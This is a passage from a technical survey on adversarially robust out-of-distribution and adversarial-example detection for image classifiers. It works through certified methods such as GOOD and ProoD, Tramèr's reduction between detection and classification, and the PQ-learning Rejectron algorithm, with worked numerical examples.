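$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad g=3-2h_1-2h_2.$$

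The detector's estimated probability that an input is ordinary is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. At the origin, where $g=3$, this is 95%. For an OOD input at (2, 0), both neurons output 2, so $g=-5$ and the probability is 0.7%.

If an attacker can change each coordinate of the OOD input by up to 0.5, $x_1$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Each neuron then outputs between 1 and 3. The output $g$ is largest when both neurons are at their lowest, which gives $3-2-2=-1$, so the estimate cannot exceed 27% anywhere in the square.

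The true worst case is better than that. In this square the two neurons always add up to $2x_1$, which is at least 3, so $g$ never exceeds −3 and the estimate never exceeds 4.7%. The interval method gives a looser limit because it uses $x_2=-0.5$ for one neuron and $x_2=0.5$ for the other, which no single input can do. Its limit is always valid, but it tends to get looser with each layer, and may be useless in a deep network that was not trained to keep it tight. Designers therefore replace the inner maximum in the training objective with this limit, so that training adjusts the weights to tighten it.

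### Three certificates

The oldest of the three methods, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), comes from *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019). It adds two density models to the classifier's output layer, one for ordinary data and one for OOD data, each a mixture of bell curves. The classifier's confidence provably approaches $1/K$ far from the training data. CCU also limits the confidence in certain neighbourhoods of uniform noise. Its bell curves are too crude to separate one kind of photograph from another closer to the data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked images of house numbers with a perturbation budget of 0.01, the AUROC of a CCU network trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.971 to 0.148.

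Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD) computes an upper limit on a network's confidence in a neighbourhood of an OOD image, using interval bounds on the differences between all pairs of logits. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% as long as an attacker changes each pixel by no more than 0.01.

On CIFAR-10, enforcing such a limit around every OOD training image made the network less confident on ordinary images too, because the OOD collection still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues got a better compromise by enforcing the limit on only the easiest 80% of the OOD images in each batch.

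GOOD also restricts the classifier to fairly shallow networks, which limits its accuracy. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, moves the proof into a small separate network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is ordinary. The system combines this with a classifier of any design:

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-q(x)\big)\frac1K.$$

Even if an attacker drives the classifier's confidence to 100%, the combined confidence cannot exceed $\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x)$. With ten classes and the two-neuron detector's limit of 27% on $q(x)$, this bound is 34%.

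ProoD also keeps the last-layer weights of the small network negative, like the two weights of −2 in the example. If an input moves far to the right, the neurons' outputs grow, $g$ falls without limit and the confidence tends to $1/K$. This guarantee needs the output of at least one neuron in the last hidden layer to keep growing. At (−100, 0), both neurons in the example output zero, so the detector still rates the input as 95% ordinary. Meinke and colleagues found no direction where this happens in the cases they checked.

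The table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images and an attack budget of 0.01 per pixel. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the detector's AUROC under any attack within that budget.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
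| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0 |
| GOOD (80%) | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD's guarantee barely reduces accuracy, and its last two figures are so close that a better attack could do little more damage. But 0.533 is little better than guessing. A system in use also needs a threshold. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, neither ProoD nor any other method at the time could guarantee a useful limit on the share of attacked OOD images that get through.

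The guarantee is much stronger when the training and OOD images differ more. For a GOOD network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD images, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.981 at three times the budget. For a GOOD network trained on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the OOD images, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.033 at a budget of 0.3. Some letters look just like digits, and altering each pixel by up to 0.3 can change the others substantially.

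Each GOOD or ProoD certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one OOD image that the evaluator already has. An attacker who can start from any image can choose one for which the computed limit on confidence is high.

### Ordinary images remain exposed

None of the three certificates covers ordinary images that an attacker has altered, so the attacker can still turn one into an indistinguishable image that the classifier gets wrong. In ProoD, $q(x)$ stays high for the altered image, so the classifier's wrong answer passes through.

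Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out robustness around ordinary images because it reduces accuracy. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison, provable robustness from interval bounds around ordinary CIFAR-10 images, at a budget of 2/255, came with an accuracy of 71.2%, while GOOD, which uses bounds around OOD images only, reached 90.1%. A designer who wants both kinds of robustness can combine ProoD with an adversarially trained classifier, with the usual loss of accuracy.

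"Robust detection" can therefore refer to resistance against quite different attacks:

| Method | Ordinary image altered to get a wrong label | Ordinary image altered to be rejected | OOD image altered to be accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULL labelling | tested, with substitute networks only | not tested | not tested |
| CCAT | tested | not tested | tested, from noise only |
| Chen and colleagues' boundary check | tested | tested | not tested |
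| GOOD and ProoD | not tested | not tested | tested and certified |

### Results from 2026

Two recent detectors fill in different columns of that table. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to an input many times and computes an existing OOD score for each copy. It takes the median $S_{\text{med}}$ of these scores and also their typical deviation from it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, on the theory that scores are less stable for OOD inputs. Here a high score means ordinary, and the final score is

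$$\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big),$$

where $S_{95}$ is the level that 95% of ordinary inputs exceed. Suppose this level is 5, the median is 7 and $\lambda$ is 1. A stable input with a deviation of 0.5 scores 11, and an unstable one with a deviation of 2 scores 8. An input with a median below 5 gets no bonus for stability, since some OOD inputs have scores that are low but perfectly steady.

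Stoica and colleagues used PGD to attack CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 detectors, making ordinary images look OOD and OOD images look ordinary. They report that their method, ROSS, improves on earlier ones by up to 40 AUROC points. Adding more noise made ROSS more robust but worsened detection when there was no attack. They argue that ROSS resists gradient attacks because it computes no gradients. This argument is weak because an attacker can estimate the gradient of a noisy score by averaging over many copies, as Tramèr and colleagues did against other defences. Neither attack was designed to get an ordinary image accepted under a wrong label.

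Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested only that attack. They keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a verifier. For each training image, a seven-step PGD search looks for a change of up to 8/255 per pixel that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong label and the verifier miss the true one. They then train the verifier to give the changed image its true label. In use, the anomaly score is one minus the verifier's probability for the label the classifier gave. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but the method requires a second network and has a false rejection rate of 5.1% to 5.6%.

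The table gives results against attackers who knew both networks. The last column is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the verifier accepted.

| Data | Attack | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | each pixel by up to 8/255 | 0.791 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance up to 3 | 0.645 | 96% |
| House numbers | each pixel by up to 8/255 | 0.808 | 57% |
| House numbers | Euclidean distance up to 3 | 0.715 | 95% |
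| STL-10 | each pixel by up to 8/255 | 0.799 | 51% |
| STL-10 | Euclidean distance up to 3 | 0.879 | 38% |

The verifier let more than half of the attacks through, but energy, softmax confidence and a simplified Mahalanobis distance let through about 97% or more when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them directly. The verifier did better because it was trained against attacks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 99.8% of attacks got past it without this training, compared with 53.8% with it. Making the training attacks imitate the internal activations of the target class improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered images but made detection slightly worse.

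### Other OOD data, other kinds of change

The high acceptance rates for Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 and house numbers may partly reflect the size of the changes, as well as a failure to generalise from one type of change to another. Changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a budget of 3 allows much larger changes than any in the verifier's training. On STL-10, where images have 96 by 96 pixels, the same change per value moves an image by 5.2, which is more than the Euclidean budget of 3. That would explain why the verifier did better on STL-10. CCAT's results suggest that training for low confidence helps with unfamiliar types of change, although Chen and colleagues' stronger attacks make the original figures look optimistic.

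The choice of OOD training data matters just as much. When Meinke and colleagues switched to a different collection of OOD training photographs, every method they tried had trouble telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. GOOD and ProoD do give useful guarantees for image collections they never trained on, and ProoD's guarantees extend to changes about three times as large as those in its training.

The clearest failure was on smooth noise. ProoD's small network for CIFAR-100, which had trained on photographs as its OOD data, scored smooth noise as more likely to be in-distribution than real CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.296. Without an attack, the full system still detected the noise, with an AUROC of 0.989, because its classifier had low confidence on it. Under attack, the classifier's confidence rose, the small network didn't compensate, and the AUROC fell to 0.090.

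## Whether detecting evasion is easier than classifying correctly

Many designers of detectors have assumed that spotting a manipulated input is easier than classifying it correctly. A classifier has to work out that an altered photograph still shows a cat, while a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the detector's advantage is at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget if computing time is unlimited.

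He illustrates this with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed accuracy of 90% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and its claimed accuracy is 90% at 8/255. Apart from computing time, the two claims are equivalent. Specialists would doubt the claim for A at once, because the best real classifier reached about 79% at the time. The claim for B is harder to judge, because no detector had withstood attacks for long enough to serve as a standard of comparison.

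### What counts as robust detection

In this argument a detector $f$ is a whole system that either names a class or rejects the input, written $\bot$. It is robust on an ordinary input $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either rejects or answers $y$. Its failure rate is

$$\beta=\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\text{ for some }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon\Big].$$

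A rejection counts as a failure on the unaltered input but costs nothing on an altered one, however small the alteration.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with an ordinary "left" input at 0 and an ordinary "right" input at 5. A detector labels inputs up to 0.5 as "left" and inputs from 4.5 up as "right", and rejects those in between. It is robust on both inputs at a budget of 4, because an attacker who starts at 0 can reach at most 4, which the detector still rejects.

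A classifier built from the detector can always give an answer. It keeps the detector's label when the detector accepts an input. When the detector rejects one, the classifier searches within 2 units (half the detector's budget) for any accepted point and returns that point's label. Suppose an attacker moves the left input from 0 to 2. The detector rejects 2, so the classifier searches from 0 to 4. The only accepted points there lie between 0 and 0.5, so it correctly answers "left". If the attacker moves the input to 3 instead, the classifier searches from 1 to 5, finds only points labelled "right", and gives the wrong answer. This is why the classifier's budget is only half the detector's.

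The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at budget $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ to a point $\hat x$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away.

1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label must be $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it.
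3. Any accepted point $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ must be $y$ too.

The classifier can therefore fail at $\varepsilon/2$ only on inputs where the detector fails at $\varepsilon$. If the detector fails on 10% of inputs at 8/255, the classifier fails on at most 10% at 4/255. The classifier also makes no more errors than the detector on unaltered inputs, since it repeats every label the detector gives and searches only where the detector has wrongly rejected. (If a search finds nothing, it guesses.)

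Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a code can detect up to $k$ flipped bits, any two valid messages differ in more than $k$ bits, so a receiver can correct up to $k/2$ flips by choosing the nearest valid message.

Limits on classifiers imply limits on detectors. If no classifier for some task, however slow, can have a failure rate below $\beta$ at budget $\varepsilon$, then no detector can have one below $\beta$ at $2\varepsilon$. (The paper prints $\varepsilon/2$, but the theorem gives $2\varepsilon$.) Tramèr uses this to extend two known results about classifiers to detectors. One is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the other is that robust learning needs more training data.

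### The cost of the search

The search may take far too long to run. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network gives a different label anywhere within a set distance of an input. The classifier has to solve this problem, with rejection treated as one more label. NP-complete problems are widely believed to have no fast general solution.

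Their result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses networks designed to encode logic puzzles. On small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of seven simple attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled input by only 2% to 5% on average. But these networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and nobody can compute the exact distance for a large one.

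Tramèr's theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, but it gives an explicit recipe for a robust one that uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no extra training data. This is more than a proof that a robust classifier exists, which most researchers already assume because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data and not of computing time, though he presents this as the best reading of current evidence and has no proof of it. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images but falls short on new ones. If he is right, a slow classifier with record robustness should be as surprising as a fast one.

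### Turning a classifier into a detector

A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ also yields a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. On the line, a classifier with its boundary at 2.5 yields the detector described above, which rejects everything between 0.5 and 4.5.

To see why this works, suppose the detector accepts some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong label. The point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. Since the detector accepted $\hat x$, the classifier must give the halfway point the same wrong label. The classifier therefore makes an error within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so it is not robust there. Tramèr states this theorem for every measure of distance, although under some measures two points may have no halfway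 point. For instance, if distance is the number of changed pixels and two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 changes of both.

This direction lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the detector rejects every ordinary input on which the classifier isn't robust. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy and 79% robust accuracy would give a detector that labels only 79% of ordinary inputs correctly.

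### Auditing published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the accuracy with detection that its designers' claims implied at budget $\varepsilon$, then compared it with the accuracy of the best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claims implied the existence of a classifier that was slow but far more robust than any known one.

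Most designers had not reported the failure rate $\beta$, so he used the sum of the false rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate as an upper bound. For a detector by Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44% and imply an accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier at half the budget had an accuracy of 10%. The sum may count some images twice, so the claimed accuracies could be higher.

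| Detector | Data | Detector's budget | Accuracy claimed, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | digits | Euclidean distance 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
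| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

The claim in the top row cannot be right. A distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one with the other. Most of the inflated figures arose because the designers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of the worst case because the designers presented their detectors as robust in general.

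Passing the audit doesn't show that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* passes, although an attack designed for it had already cut its detection rate to zero. The audit also can't assess detectors whose designers reported only an AUROC, and Tramèr chose the 14 partly because their figures were easy to convert, so 12 in 14 is not an estimate for the whole field.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their figures are proved. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had 37% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a slow classifier with a record certificate would not be surprising. With unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every nearby input.

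The same check applies to newer claims. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector raised robust accuracy under an adaptive attack from 55.9% to 83.1% for one classifier, and from 6.8% to 77.4% for another. If that attack was close to the worst case, the second result implies that a slow classifier could withstand half the attack budget on about 77% of inputs, minus the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The original network withstands the full budget on only 7%. Because the gain is so large and the original network so weak, the result should be tested with stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

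### Where detection may still be easier

A factor of two in the budget is worth having. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers of the time had an accuracy of roughly 67% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255, so the theorem leaves room for a detector to gain about 12 points at 8/255. The gain shrinks if rejecting slightly altered inputs has a cost. Chen and colleagues extend the construction for two classes by letting the designer choose the width of the rejected strip along the boundary. If rejecting a change of up to $\alpha\varepsilon$ counts as an error, the best width requires a classifier that is robust at

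$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is Tramèr's $\varepsilon/2$. With $\alpha=1$ it is $\varepsilon$, and the reject option gains nothing.

Detection may also be easier against attackers with limited computing time. Tramèr's definition counts every bad input within $\varepsilon$, whether or not anyone could find it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs an artificial task in which each input carries a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but that takes a secret key to produce. The detector rejects inputs whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input must also forge its signature, which no fast algorithm can do under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker with unlimited time can forge one, so the detector is not robust by Tramèr's definition and his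 theorem does not apply to it. The slow classifier in his proof could also find a forged input during its search.

Photographs have no built-in signature of this kind, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether the idea can help with practical tasks such as image classification. The benefit also extends beyond detection, because they construct another task where a classifier that must always answer is almost perfect against time-limited attackers but no better than a coin toss against unlimited ones.

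Detectors could also be easier to train. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but none can be learned efficiently, again under a cryptographic assumption. An efficient detector for this task would imply only a slow classifier, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out such a detector.

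Marro and Lombardi give a more general reason to expect that checking inputs as they arrive has an advantage. Finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-complete, but finding weights that make the network robust on even one input is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, a class believed to be harder. The trainer has to find weights that withstand every possible change, while the attacker needs only one change that works. Their proof-of-concept defence, Counter-Attack, reverses these roles. It attacks each incoming input and rejects it if any change of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters the label. No attack within $\varepsilon$ can succeed, because the original input is a nearby point with a different label. An attacker who can make larger changes has to find a wrongly labelled point whose whole neighbourhood has the same wrong label, which is a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem. It may still be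 easy in practice if those changes can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. On an undefended network, Counter-Attack could also reject nearly every ordinary input.

### Attackers without a budget

Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover an attacker who can submit any input. An image of static, or the point (6, 12) in the two-cluster plane, has no correct class to recover, so the theorem is not an argument against using distance to reject such inputs.

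Some limits on the attacker also do not define a distance. An adversarial patch replaces one block of adjacent pixels, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Two small patches in opposite corners make a combined change that no single small patch can make, so the triangle inequality, which the proof needs, does not hold.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies an attacker who can move an input's features any distance, but only in randomly chosen directions. Classifiers that never reject an input are provably vulnerable to this attacker, while a rule that rejects features too far from every training example can resist the attack. For example, in the plane, a random line through an input at (−1, 0) almost always crosses the boundary $x_1=0$, so the attacker can fool a classifier that uses this boundary. If the rule accepts the other class only within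 1.5 of a training example at (2, 0), the line misses that disc in two-thirds of directions. The protection weakens as the attacker gains more directions to move in.

### Efficient versions of the reduction

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove a related equivalence that is efficient and needs no perturbation budget. They compare defences that flag inputs on which a fixed model is wrong with defences that may also replace the model's answer. Any defence that can correct answers also yields a detector, which flags an input when the corrected answer differs from the model's. This works because two different labels can't both be right, so a disagreement reveals an error. The argument fails for generated text, where two different answers may both be good, and they construct a generative task that allows correction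 but not detection. Because both kinds of defence may reject inputs, their theorem doesn't show that a robust system can do without rejection, which is the question Tramèr's theorem addresses.

An efficient detector is possible when the designer can bound how fast the network's scores change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin $q$, the gap between the two highest class scores. If the scores never change by more than $L$ times the Euclidean change in the input, an attack within $\varepsilon$ that changes the label must satisfy

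$$q(\hat x)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-q(x).$$

Rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ catches all such attacks without a search, since $q(x)$ is never negative. The threshold is about 0.71 when $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

The drawback is the number of false rejections. Ordinary networks have no useful known value of $L$, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimate it separately for each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at $\varepsilon=0.5$, one of their detectors rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. Adversarial training cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ on an ImageNet transformer, the method caught every attack tested and wrongly rejected 3.6% of ordinary images. Rejections come with a proof for only some attacks, 62% to 82% of them on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Checking whether the proof applies requires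 the original image, which a deployed system doesn't have.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines Tramèr's classifier-to-detector construction with training that uses the unlabelled test inputs. In theory, adding rejection to such training triples the perturbation budget it can withstand on the same data, although the learner may fail to find a suitable model. The practical version, which was allowed to reject altered images, had a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best classifier had 79% at 4/255, so the claimed accuracy is no higher than Tramèr's construction would lead us to expect.

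## Guarantees when many test inputs are seen together

When an attacker can submit any input, a proof cannot rely on a limit to how much inputs are perturbed. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds without such a limit. Its method trains a classifier on labelled data as usual, then uses a large set of unlabelled test inputs to choose which regions to reject. If the true labelling rule is simple enough, the system makes few errors on the test inputs and rejects few ordinary ones, wherever the test inputs come from. Earlier theory had no such guarantee, even for rules as simple as an interval on a line.

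### Why the system needs both rejection and the test set

Suppose the true rule labels a number "positive" if it lies in some unknown interval and "negative" otherwise. The training examples are negative at 2, positive at 4 and 6, and negative at 9. The interval must begin between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9, so a system that rejects everything in those two gaps makes no errors. A system that always answers must guess where the interval begins and ends, and an attacker can send inputs that it mislabels.

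Rejection alone is not enough when every training example is negative. With 1,000 negative examples, the positive interval could lie in any of the 1,001 gaps between and beyond them. If the system accepts inputs from the gap that contains the interval, an attacker who knows the true rule can put every test input inside the interval, and every answer will be wrong. Rejecting inputs from all the gaps would prevent this, but the system would then reject almost every input.

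Seeing the test inputs solves this problem. Suppose 1,000 of them arrive, and the system rejects all inputs in any gap that contains more than 50 of them and answers "negative" everywhere else. Errors can occur only in the gap that contains the interval, so there are at most 50. At most 19 gaps can contain more than 50 test inputs each, and 19 average gaps hold about 2% of the training distribution. An attacker who fills the 19 most probable gaps can raise the false rejection rate to at most about 9%.

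The same reasoning applies to an attacker who repeats one known error. In the two-cluster plane, the classifier mislabels a left-class point at (0.5, 0), and the distance rule accepts it because it is only 1.5 units from the nearest centre. An attacker who sends 10,000 copies of this point drives the error rate to 100%. The designer cannot prevent this in advance without knowing where the classifier's errors are. But 10,000 copies of one point stand out in the test set. Goldwasser and colleagues give a natural example: lung scans that show a new disease may each look ordinary but together form a suspicious cluster.

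Some systems already classify their inputs in batches, and others can apply the rejection step later. For example, an image filter could label uploads immediately and run the rejection step on each day's uploads together at night. Labelling a sample of the test inputs would often be simpler, but it isn't always possible. A messaging platform may have labels only for public messages because privacy rules stop anyone from labelling private ones.

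### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the test inputs. Let $f$ be the true labelling rule, $h$ the trained classifier and $S$ the accepted region. Two quantities measure performance:

$$\mathrm{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big],\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[h(x)\neq f(x)\text{ and }x\in S\big].$$

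The first is the false rejection rate, and the second is the share of test inputs that the system accepts and labels wrongly. An algorithm PQ-learns a class of rules if, given enough examples, it achieves

$$\mathrm{rej}_P+\mathrm{err}_Q\le\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every rule in the class and every pair of distributions $P$ and $Q$. (The tolerance $\epsilon$ is not a perturbation budget.)

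The definition counts rejections on $P$ because no general limit on test rejections is possible. If every test input is foreign, the system may have to reject them all. By the total variation bound, the share of test inputs rejected is still at most $\mathrm{rej}_P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, but this limit can be very loose. Suppose a mushroom classifier has trained on 100 equally common species, and the test inputs come equally from nine of those species and one new one. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a system that rejects only the new species rejects 10% of the test inputs.

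The error rate $\mathrm{err}_Q$ is the share of all test inputs, including rejected ones, that the system mislabels. A system that rejects 80% of the test inputs and mislabels 10% therefore meets a 10% limit on $\mathrm{err}_Q$, even though half of its answers are wrong. The definition also doesn't limit errors on ordinary inputs, but a designer can add such a limit by mixing ordinary inputs into the test set.

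### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm behind the guarantee, takes $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs.

1. Train a classifier $h$ from the class that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one, $c$, that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs still accepted.
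3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the interval example, suppose $h$ answers "negative" everywhere. Each $c$ is then an interval that fits inside one gap, and the algorithm first rejects the intervals that contain the most test inputs.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary learning algorithm and an artificial data set. The data set contains $n+1$ copies of each training example with the label $h$ gives it, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on this data agrees with $h$ on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.

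The limit on errors holds because the true rule $f$ agrees with $h$ on all the training examples and is therefore a candidate for $c$. If $h$ mislabelled accepted inputs making up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all of them, and the algorithm could not have stopped. So when it stops, at most a share $\epsilon$ of the test set is both accepted and mislabelled. This holds with certainty, whatever the test inputs are.

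The limit on false rejections is harder to prove. No round rejects a training example, and each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. If $2n$ ordinary inputs are drawn and split at random into a training half and a fresh half, and an accepted region leaves out $s$ of them, the chance that all $s$ land in the fresh half is at most $2^{-s}$.

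The algorithm could have produced many different regions, but their number is limited. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The class can label $2n$ points in at most $(2n)^d$ ways, and at most $2/\epsilon$ classifiers determine the region, so there are at most $(2n)^{2d/\epsilon}$ possibilities. Multiplying this number by $2^{-s}$ and setting the result equal to $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of fresh ordinary inputs rejected is at most

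$$\frac1n\Big(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\Big).$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore means fewer errors but more false rejections.

### What the bound gives in numbers

For future inputs from $Q$, Goldwasser and colleagues balance the two at

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and prove that $\mathrm{err}_Q\le2\epsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P\le\epsilon^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take $d=10$, which is the VC dimension of a linear classifier with nine features and a constant. With $n=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$,

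$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{80\times12.21}{100{,}000}}+\frac{8\times7.38}{100{,}000}\approx0.0988+0.0006\approx0.10.$$

The system mislabels at most about 20% of test inputs and rejects at most about 10% of ordinary ones.

This theorem assumes that $Q$ is fixed before anyone knows $h$. A second theorem covers a white-box attacker who sees the training data, $h$, the true rule and the ordinary inputs waiting to be classified, and can replace any number of them. The attacker can also calculate which region the algorithm will reject in response to any set of inputs. The guarantee still holds. It is even tighter, because it covers only the batch at hand and makes no promise about future inputs:

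$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2 2n}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The table gives both sets of limits for $d=10$ and $\delta=0.01$. In the last column, the limit applies separately to errors and to rejections of inputs the attacker did not change, each measured as a share of the batch.

| Training examples, and as many test inputs | Future test inputs mislabelled | Ordinary inputs rejected | White-box attacker, one batch |
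|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57% | 29% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

These limits depend heavily on the complexity of the class. A linear filter that uses the 500 words of Biggio and colleagues' spam experiment has a VC dimension of 501. With 100,000 examples, $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.70, so the limit on future errors exceeds 100% and is useless. Large neural networks are far more complex than this filter.

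### How much better an algorithm could do

When the test inputs come from the training distribution, the error of ordinary learning shrinks roughly as $d/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as much data. Under PQ learning, the error shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for every class.

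In their proof, an attacker hides a few positive inputs among many negative ones. With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, ordinary inputs are spread evenly over 800,000 possible values. The attacker uses only 2,828 of these values, ten of which are positive. The training examples cover about an eighth of all the values, so most of the attacker's values, including most of the ten positive ones, probably remain unseen. If the system rejects the attacker's unseen values, it also rejects at least about 0.18% of ordinary inputs. If it labels them negative, it mislabels at least five in 2,828 test inputs, also about 0.18%, and labelling them positive causes far more errors.

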